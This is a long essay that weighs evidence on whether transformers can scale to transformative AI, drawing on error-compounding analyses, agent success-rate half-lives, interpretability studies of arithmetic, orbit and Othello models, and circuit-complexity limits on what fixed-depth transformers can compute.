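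Differences between neural networks and the brain are easy to find, but most are weak evidence about whether networks can scale. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* points out that some networks get worse as they train on more data before they get better, which would be odd in a student studying flashcards. That may be a sign of inefficiency, but it doesn't show that the networks stop improving. Patel's believer argues for scaling on the grounds that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. Perhaps evolution mostly scaled up a design that worked, but this comparison, like the one with the student, is weak evidence about transformers.

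### Errors compound

LeCun does give a mechanism in his argument from compounding errors. In slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023, under the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", he pointed out that a language model adds each token to the ones it has already written and might go wrong at any step. If it gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. With a 1% error rate per step, it completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time.

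*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that this formula assumes the error rate is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that nobody ever repairs a mistake. If the model, or a program that checks its work, catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time. At 1,000 steps the success rate is back to 37%. Success still declines exponentially with the number of steps, but repair lets the model complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate.

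The formula can equally support optimism. The number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, this gives about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% will score almost the same on a test of short questions, but can do tasks ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues then tested this by giving models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, naming one word per turn, and asking for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of those that answered directly, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 1% error rate per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

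The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes there were, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models did better after a long record of correct answers, but increasing model size didn't eliminate the effect of earlier errors. However, Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning maintained their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

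Plain language models, then, did worse than LeCun's formula predicts, and fixing this took a change in training, not just scale. In a single turn, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, couldn't get past six. Adding up a list is much simpler than a real job, where a plan may turn out to be wrong halfway through. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient.

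Real jobs don't divide into identical steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by how long a task takes a person. He used results that the research organisation METR had published on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. He proposed that an AI agent (a model that carries out a task through many actions) has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate on a task of t minutes is then

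S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes. With a constant failure rate, it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, whereas METR measured 15 minutes. The predicted length is 9 minutes for 90% reliability and about 51 seconds for 99%. METR found that the task length at 50% reliability doubled every seven months. At that pace, Ord calculated, 99% reliability on tasks of a given length arrives about four years after 50% reliability. People seemed to do better than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours (eight half-lives), but their actual rate was above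 20%. Perhaps people are better at recovering from mistakes, although Ord warned that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

In early 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. Fergus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve and found that agents' failure rates seemed to fall as a task went on, which would improve their prospects on long tasks. But the same pattern can appear when some tasks simply have higher failure rates than others. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half carry 50%. Success rates are then 70% for one-hour tasks, 53% for two-hour tasks and 43% for three-hour tasks. The apparent failure rate drops from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, even though each task's hourly failure rate stays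 constant.

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can't distinguish between these explanations, so he tried to do so using repeated runs of the same task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, he found evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. In the newer release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or only estimated how long they would take. His preprint relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and AI tools did much of the derivation and writing, so it is early to trust his evidence about failure rates. His proof about the curves is more solid, and nobody can yet tell from them whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

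### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known experiment of this kind. They gave models puzzles that become harder with more pieces. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river. The researchers compared models that write out long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1, with versions of the same models that don't, such as V3.

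Shojaee and colleagues found three ranges of difficulty. On easy puzzles, the plain models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The researchers concluded that reasoning delays the collapse but that both kinds have the same fundamental limitations.

A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within weeks and objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. The number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each disk, so a full list for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, and a model may stop because it is running out of room. Some of the river puzzles also had no solution, but the scoring program still marked models as failing when they didn't solve them. The human author credits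 Claude Opus with most of the writing, but this doesn't affect the objections, since anyone can check them.

The objection about impossible puzzles removes only the results for those puzzles. The objection about length holds only for the largest towers. At about ten tokens per move, 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens, but seven disks take 127 moves and about 1,300 tokens. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that performance had already begun to collapse after five or six disks. Written reasoning adds to the total, but lack of room is an unlikely explanation for failures at that size.

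Compounding errors explain the collapse better. With a constant 1% error per move, a model would solve five disks 73% of the time, six disks 53%, eight disks 8% and nine disks 0.6%. Plotted against the number of disks, the success rate seems to drop suddenly, even though no single move has become harder. Sinha and colleagues interpret Apple's result this way, with the models having the right plan, since they follow it correctly for many moves before making a mistake.

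Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, tested this by removing the slips. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write long reasoning, on a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. A program threw away any answer that was too long or badly formatted, because such answers were more often wrong, and kept calling the model until one answer led every other by three votes. The system made every move correctly.

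If a model is right with probability p and there is one tempting wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what they measured for short answers, a single attempt at each move would have essentially no chance of finishing. Requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring three gives 99.9%. But the vote has to happen at each move. If each call covers many moves, two answers rarely agree exactly, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. This may be why Sinha and colleagues got so little from majority votes on long answers.

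Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one and the errors are mostly independent. A model that misunderstands the problem will misunderstand it in every vote. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves, whereas tasks like designing an experiment or running a company don't come already divided. They refuted the claim that a system built on a language model must break down on long tasks, but they didn't show that it can work out the strategy and steps for itself.

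Apple's narrower finding still holds. Reasoning models from early 2025, working without help in a single long answer, failed partway through procedures that a patient person could finish with pencil and paper. This doesn't establish a fundamental limit on reasoning.

### How the "cannot" claims turned out

Sceptics have also made claims specific enough to check later. The table leaves out many others, and people tend to remember the embarrassing ones, so it can't show how often sceptics are right in general.

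| Claim | What happened | Scale or an added method? |
|---|---|---|
| After GPT-3: larger networks of the same kind won't learn arithmetic on problems of any length | Large models still failed beyond six additions without written reasoning; GPT-5 with it managed 2,176 (Sinha and colleagues) | Added method |
| LeCun, January 2022: no model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | GPT-4 could answer such questions about a year later | Probably mostly scale |
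| *How I’m thinking about GPT-N*: later GPT models will struggle to apply physical principles; GPT-3 scored 35% on physics questions where guessing gives 25% | Leading models passed 80% on many question-answering tests by 2025 (Sinha and colleagues) | Both |
| The same essay: a completely different architecture will soon overtake transformers | Transformers still lead, though some models now mix in recurrent layers | Neither |
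| Patel's sceptic, December 2023: nobody has shown that reinforcement learning can increase a model's underlying abilities | DeepSeek-V3 couldn't chain four additions; R1, its reasoning version, chained over 100 (Sinha and colleagues) | Added method |
| The same sceptic: models are terrible at long coding tasks; GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the problems in one test | Ten models in METR's newer data had a 50% success rate at 100 minutes or more (Zhao) | Both |
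| The same sceptic: models need vastly more data than people | Still true, and Amodei agrees | Neither |

LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn the fact in his example from text, because nobody bothers to write it down. But people did write about it once the interview was online, so a correct answer to his exact question proves little. Correct answers about a cup on a tray or a dog on a moving rug are better evidence against his claim that text lacks the information, though a model could answer all of these correctly and still be no use for controlling a robot.

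Patel's sceptic could also defend his claim by saying that reinforcement learning brought out an ability DeepSeek-V3 already had, and that its "underlying" abilities never changed. Without a test for underlying ability, he could defend the claim this way against any result.

The critics' claim about arithmetic was right about the network itself, which still has trouble with arithmetic when it can't write out its reasoning. They were wrong if they concluded that systems built on the network would have the same trouble. Much the same is true of the claim about compounding errors. So a critic can be right about an architecture and still give bad advice about what companies will be able to build with it.

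### Optimists take shortcuts too

Patel's believer argues that performance has improved consistently over eight orders of magnitude of compute, so we should expect the same over the next eight. He tells the sceptic to stop theorising and look at the trend. Like "it fails at X", this argument has gaps. It assumes that the loss will keep falling, that lower loss will keep producing useful ability, and that the world can supply the compute and data. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, which supports the first assumption over that range. That result doesn't show that there will be enough data, and the sceptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more data than seems to exist.

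The trend has held, as optimists say, but the line is also less encouraging than it looks on a chart with logarithmic axes. Ord said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This corresponds to error being proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. Two more halvings would therefore take a trillion times as much compute.

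The length of tasks that AI systems could complete doubled every seven months in METR's measurements. Under the compounding formula, each doubling requires cutting the error per step by about half. If that error fell only in proportion to the loss, compute would have had to grow about a millionfold every seven months, which it did not. So either errors on tasks fall much faster than the loss does, or reinforcement learning, written reasoning and tools supplied a large part of the progress. Optimists who credit all of the progress to scale ignore these other possible sources, as do critics who consider only the plain network.

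Another problem with the argument that "scale has always worked" is that a method can work very well on one version of a task and never succeed on the next. Searching ahead with handwritten rules for judging positions was enough to beat the best human chess players, and in 1997 someone could have drawn a very convincing trend line through the chess results. The same approach never beat the best human Go players.

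Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040. This forecast is reasonable, but it can't test whether scaling alone is enough, because it would also come true if AGI came mainly from a new algorithm.

### What would make a critique count as evidence

A critique becomes useful once it specifies in advance the class of tasks, the scale of the model, the resources the model may use, and the result that would prove the critic wrong. For example, instead of claiming that "language models can't carry out long procedures", a critic could predict that a transformer with no tools and at most 50,000 tokens of output will solve fewer than one in ten Tower of Hanoi puzzles with ten disks and random starting positions, at any training budget up to 100 times that of GPT-5.

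Random starting positions make it harder for the model to recite a solution from its training data, and the scorer can check that every puzzle is solvable. Ten disks need at most 1,023 moves, so the list fits within the limit. The training budget keeps critics from falling back on the claim that the model will fail at some size, and optimists from promising success at a size nobody will ever pay for.

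The rule about resources matters most for critiques of architecture. The critic should test the model with and without written reasoning, and state a prediction for each. If the model succeeds only with written reasoning, that would count against the view that plain scaling is enough, but it would not weaken the case for transformers with additions.

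## Can looking inside a network show whether it will scale?

A critic who expects a failure to persist in larger models needs a mechanism that explains it. The most direct way to find one is to study the inside of a trained network, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers can inspect every weight and intermediate number, but the numbers are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out what each one does.

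People often use such findings to predict whether networks will scale. Pessimists conclude from a network that adds numbers using a collection of shortcuts that it doesn't understand addition, and that larger networks will also fail on unfamiliar problems. If a network contains a general algorithm, or a model of the world its data came from, optimists conclude that training produces general methods and that more training will produce more of them. Researchers have found evidence of both kinds of mechanism, sometimes in the same network.

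### Addition by rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They mainly used activation patching. They ran a model on "21 + 17 =" and saved its activations (the numbers it computes between its input and its output), then ran it on "226 − 68 =" while replacing one component's output with the saved version. If this moves the model's answer away from 158 and towards 38, that component matters for arithmetic.

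This gave them a circuit, meaning a small set of components that performs most of the computation. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the small ordinary networks in the middle and later layers produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value, the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

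Within those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, and most of them followed simple rules. One neuron becomes active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely. Some others become active when the first number is even. The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these. Each rule makes 158 slightly more likely, but none gives the answer alone. Deleting all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems its rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

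Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and suggest that better mathematics may require fundamental changes to training and architectures. However, their experiments don't isolate the effect of the architecture. Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most closely, reads each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that children use to add in columns. They acknowledge that a model reading one digit at a time might work differently. The models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

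The rules may also be more capable than the word "shortcuts" suggests. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, and another computes its last digit, 5. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the two paths together give exactly 95. Each path alone looks like a shortcut, but the combination is a correct method for any sum that the model can estimate closely enough. Whether it counts as an algorithm depends on how large the sums can get before the estimate is too rough.

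### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions also learns the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, and 1 is a perfect score.)

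The researchers fine-tuned the network instead of inspecting its activations, training it a little further on a new task, to output the force on each planet. Someone who knew Newton's law would need few examples to do this, but the network did it badly. The researchers then searched for the formula that best matched its answers, and got a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and didn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had been given the planets' true masses, velocities and relative positions.

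In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of this failure to the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions, which makes it weaker evidence that transformers can predict without understanding than it first appears. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and made every bin a token. A transformer starts with random numbers for each token, so at first two neighbouring bins are no more alike than two distant ones. The network's map of space was still poor after training, when Liu and colleagues could recover a bin's true position from the numbers for its token with an R² of only 0.86. In their own small experiments, eight times as many bins required about eleven times as much data for an equally good map.

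They then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up. With 100 past positions available, the network represented the shape of each planet's ellipse (R² of about 0.998) and predicted by continuing the curve, roughly as Kepler did before Newton. They could read the force from its activations less well, with an R² of about 0.9. When they allowed it only the last two positions, this rose to 0.999. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt,

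next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

so a network that has only two positions needs the acceleration, which follows from the force.

With the same architecture, the input format and window length determined whether the network represented ellipses or forces. Vafa's result is therefore weak evidence about the limits of transformers, but good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the underlying law. The network that used ellipses predicted long stretches of orbit better than the one that used forces, so the training objective didn't favour Newton's laws.

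Liu's result has weaknesses too. It depends on linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the activations. A probe can show that information about the force is present, but not that the network uses it. The researchers also knew to try a window of two because they already knew Newton's law, and nobody would have that help with an undiscovered law.

### Algorithms, boards and plans

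The neatest algorithms come from small networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that had learned to add modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours. It turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with a standard identity:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

This method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that weren't in the training data. Other researchers have found similar angle-like features in ordinary language models, but Nikankin and colleagues consider them only one part of a messier mechanism.

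Language models also contain some simple, very general mechanisms. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a story introduces "Agnieszka Wolańska", the head makes "Wolańska" more likely the next time "Agnieszka" appears, even if the name never occurred in training. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that Anthropic found mechanisms for copying and pattern-matching as soon as it began studying language models in 2021.

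Researchers have drawn different conclusions about Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could recover the state of the board from its activations, and this became a standard example of a world model. Later probes gave different results depending on whether researchers labelled the discs by colour or by whose turn it was. In 2024, another group concluded that the network computed the board state with a bag of heuristics.

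Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned networks trained on Othello to output the whole board. Many of the boards were wrong, but they often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had apparently learned about as much of the board as they needed to predict legal moves, which was all that training rewarded. This limitation comes more from the training objective than from the architecture.

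Large commercial models appear to have something more flexible. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, looks for the concepts that its Claude models have ready to put into words. For each word, the researchers calculated the pattern of activations that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They could then list the words whose patterns were strongest at any point in the network.

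Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has a pattern for "spider" active in its middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

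Another experiment confirmed the *Biology* paper's finding that Claude plans its rhymes. When given the first line of a couplet, ending in "night", the model represented "fight" internally before it began the second line, which it ended with "coming fight". When researchers replaced that representation with one for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model was choosing earlier words to suit the ending.

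A model can also use the same concept in many tasks. Replacing the concept "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

When they deleted the ten most active of these patterns at each position, the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. With the heaviest deletion, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. The researchers interpret this as a split between automatic and flexible processing. But they also suggest defining a task as automatic if the model can still do it after the deletion, and under that definition the deletion couldn't prove them wrong.

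These experiments are better evidence than a probe because they change the model's behaviour, and they were done on models that people use for real work. They support the optimists' claim that large transformers learn some reusable reasoning steps, but they don't show how much of the models' ability depends on those steps.

### Patterns that mean less than they seem

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how easy it is to see meaning in a network where there may be little. A common way to interpret a neuron is to find the sentences that activate it most and look for what they have in common. The researchers did this with BERT, an early transformer from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those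 from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

Two annotators both found a pattern for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. The researchers' explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection covers only part of the space, so going far enough in almost any direction leads to a cluster of similar sentences, whether or not the direction means anything.

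Newer tools can mislead in a similar way. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model then writes a description of each feature, and a test measures how well the description predicts which text activates it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. The random copies hadn't learned anything, but their features often scored about as well as those of the trained models. The trained models had a clearer lead at small sizes than at large ones.

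The features differed in a way the scores didn't capture. In random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, however deep the layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. So sparse autoencoders can find learned features, but a readable description with a high score isn't enough to show that a feature was learned.

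Interventions are harder to misread, but researchers dispute them too. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that some methods of swapping part of a network's activations can also create illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that Makelov's group defined an illusion in a way that would also rule out good explanations. They attributed the illusions the group saw in practice to how it had trained and evaluated the method.

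### Four gaps between a mechanism and a forecast

Suppose a researcher has avoided these illusions and found a real mechanism. To get from there to a forecast about scaling, we would still have to assume four things:

1. The mechanisms found so far are typical of the whole network.
2. A larger network would work the same way.
3. What people can read in a network is what makes it general, and what they can't read isn't.
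4. The resulting forecast would survive a test.

Researchers have examined very little of any large model. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's features. It had also found only a small number of circuits by hand and expected there to be millions. The known circuits are probably unrepresentative, because people find the simple ones first. For instance, Nikankin and colleagues located their circuit using four-token problems that the models answered correctly.

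The network that learned addition modulo 113 was tiny, and Vafa's orbit network had less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters. Nikankin and colleagues provide better evidence about larger models, because they found similar rules in both Llama 3 8B and the 70-billion-parameter version. Apparently, a ninefold increase in size didn't replace the rules with column addition. But a larger model could still get more sums right by having more rules, or more precise ones, without using a different kind of mechanism.

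Heap's random networks had readable features without having learned anything. A readable mechanism that training did produce may still be narrow, like the neuron for answers between 150 and 180. General abilities may also depend on parts that nobody can read yet. The patterns that Anthropic's researchers could put into words never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. When they replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as it read a question about a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so that ability evidently didn't depend on the readable pattern.

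Predictions based on studies of a network's internals can fail. Someone who read Vafa's paper in July 2025 might have forecast that transformers couldn't learn to represent gravitational force from orbits. By February 2026, Liu and colleagues had produced one that apparently did, without making it larger. Nikankin's rules also did poorly at explaining which problems a model gets wrong. The researchers expected that too few rules might cover the problems the model failed, but on average more rules covered those problems than the ones it solved. Together, the rules supported the correct answer only slightly more on the solved problems.

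### Would shortcuts be enough?

A large model might still be transformative even if, as the pessimists believe, it is mostly shortcuts. In column addition, each step involves adding two digits and possibly a carried 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. A model could handle all 200 with shortcuts, write down each digit and carry, and add numbers of any length, apart from occasional slips. The written steps would supply the general method, so the network would need only the shortcuts.

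This works because people already know how to break addition into small, familiar steps, but research often requires a step that nobody has written about. The orbit network was excellent at the task it was trained on but gave nonsensical answers to a new question about the same planets. That is a reason to doubt that a collection of shortcuts will make scientific discoveries.

Shortcuts matter more for some routes to transformative AI than for others. Under Karnofsky's definition, AI could qualify as transformative by doing work that accounts for most of the world's jobs. Much of that work resembles work people have done before, so a model with enough shortcuts might manage it. Shortcuts are less likely to be enough if the AI has to do everything human scientists do. In either case, the forecast depends on how quickly shortcuts come to cover more tasks as data and compute increase, and a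 list of the shortcuts in one model doesn't provide that rate.

The clean algorithms that optimists cite are similarly limited as evidence. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible questions, each with one right answer, and the network that learned it did nothing else. That result refutes the claim that neural networks can only interpolate, but it doesn't show how often training finds a general rule. Training can also miss one, as it did with the networks that failed to learn Conway's Game of Life.

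For open-ended work, researchers also wouldn't know what to search for inside a network, because nobody knows what the right algorithm for choosing a research project would look like. Induction heads and the mechanism in the spider experiment are more relevant than the toy networks because they arose from training on general text and work with many different concepts, but connecting two known facts is still much simpler than running a laboratory.

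### What would make it evidence

Interpretability would provide much stronger evidence about scaling if researchers intervened on a mechanism to show that it causes a behaviour, tracked it across models of several sizes, and used it to predict a failure they had not yet observed. Some studies have met part of this standard.

Nikankin's group and Anthropic both intervened on the models' internals. The best-known study of how internals change with size is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues. In models of many sizes, they found that induction heads formed at the same point in training as a sudden improvement in the models' ability to learn from their input. They had strong causal evidence only for small models with only attention layers, and correlational evidence for larger ones.

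Anthropic's 2026 study compared three models on the spider-type questions and found about 27, 35 and 35 successes out of 50. Larger models may rely more on readable intermediate steps, but a difference of eight successes could be chance, the rate didn't rise from Sonnet to Opus, and the method might work better on some models than others.

In the same study, the researchers did test a prediction. If a model's silent reasoning relies on things it might say later, then training it to state ethical principles when interrupted should also improve its behaviour when nobody interrupts it. The training did improve its behaviour, and deleting the newly trained patterns removed most of the improvement. However, the prediction was about the effect of a training method, not a failure in a larger model.

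Vafa and colleagues came closer to predicting failures. They gave networks small datasets with arbitrary labels for each state of a game or puzzle, and checked whether the networks then treated equivalent states alike and different states differently. Although this tests behaviour rather than mechanism, networks that did worse on it also did worse when fine-tuned on new questions about the Othello board, such as which player had more discs.

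None of these studies used a mechanism in small models to forecast a failure in a larger one. The two-path account of addition could support such a forecast. If the last digit is reliable and the estimate sometimes misses, wrong answers should usually be off by exactly 10 or 20, and rarely by 3. Suppose the standard deviation of the estimate's error is 1% of the sum. For sums near 250, the estimate would be within 5 of the right answer about 95% of the time, but for sums near 2,500, only about 16%. Researchers could measure this error in three sizes of model, extrapolate to a fourth, and publish the expected accuracy before testing it. If the fourth did much better than forecast, interventions could show whether its estimates had improved or it had started to add in a different way.

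A forecast about architecture also needs a comparison between architectures. Vafa and colleagues made one with a very simple puzzle, in which a marker moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of five positions. They trained five kinds of network to predict legal moves, then applied their test. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Network | Treats the same position alike | Treats different positions differently |
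|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Mamba-2 (a modern recurrent design) | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Classical recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Mamba (its predecessor) | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 |

Every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time, so ordinary accuracy would have hidden these differences. The recurrent networks all did better than the transformer, as one might expect on a task that only requires keeping track of a position. On Othello the transformer had the highest score for treating identical boards alike and nearly the lowest for distinguishing different ones, so its disadvantage may be specific to certain tasks. The comparison didn't vary network size, so it doesn't show whether the transformer would catch up with scale.

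## What can transformers and recurrent networks not compute?

A proof can sometimes settle whether making a network larger would remove a weakness, which Vafa's small experiment couldn't. Theorists study an architecture's expressivity, the set of problems that some setting of its weights can solve. If no setting solves a problem, no amount of training will. Even if such a setting exists, training may not find it, and whether it does is a question of learnability.

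### Circuits of fixed depth

The proofs treat a network as a circuit, which is a set of simple gates connected without loops. Each gate reads some bits and outputs one. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another when everything else happens in parallel. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists use a separate circuit for every input length n and ask how fast the circuits grow as n increases.

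TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates at most polynomial in the input length n. These circuits use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. For example, one threshold gate can compute whether a motion has a majority among a million votes. In NC¹, depth can grow in proportion to log n, so doubling the input length adds a fixed number of layers, but each gate takes only two input bits.

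NC¹ includes everything in TC⁰, because a tree of two-input gates can do the counting that a threshold gate does. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even proved that there is a problem outside TC⁰ that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in a single pass, can solve only problems in TC⁰. Each layer does arithmetic at each position, and attention adds up contributions from all n positions. A constant-depth threshold circuit, the kind that defines TC⁰, can do both. Reproducing the whole transformer takes a fixed number of these circuits in sequence, so the total depth stays constant.

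For an input of length n, the proof allows each number in the network a small multiple of log n bits, which is enough for one position to point to any other. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, which is even more restrictive for long inputs. The bound applies as n grows without limit, so it doesn't rule out success on short inputs. It also doesn't cover models that read back their own output, as in chain of thought.

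Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that such a transformer can't solve perfectly if standard conjectures hold, including systems of linear equations, planning, and satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true). Planning and satisfiability are poor evidence against transformers in particular, since no known computer program solves every large case in a reasonable time either. A better example would be a problem that a patient person finds easy.

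### Five cups

Put balls A to E under five cups and start swapping what is under them:

| Step | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Swap 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| Swap 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| Swap 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |

Ball A ends under cup 5. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends under cup 3. Working out the current state of something after a sequence of changes is called state tracking.

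Attention has trouble with this because it computes a weighted sum, and a sum is the same in any order. Position codes mark when each swap happened, but the effect of a swap on ball A depends on where the ball was at the time, and no single token contains that information. A transformer could apply one swap per layer, but a thousand swaps would need a thousand layers.

With three cups there is a way around this. Number the cups 0, 1 and 2. If a swap involves two cups whose numbers add up to c, it moves the ball from cup p to cup c − p, where we keep only the remainder after division by 3. This works even if the ball is under the cup that nobody touched: swapping cups 0 and 1 sends a ball under cup 2 to 1 − 2 = −1, which is cup 2 again. After three swaps, the ball is under cup

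c₃ − c₂ + c₁ − p

so a network can give the swaps alternating signs and add them all up at once, without ever working out where the ball was in between. This calculation is in TC⁰. A more complicated shortcut exists for four cups.

Nobody knows of a constant-depth circuit that can track five cups through any number of swaps. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects is NC¹-complete, meaning that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into it. Such a circuit would therefore make TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class. If the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can follow five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass.

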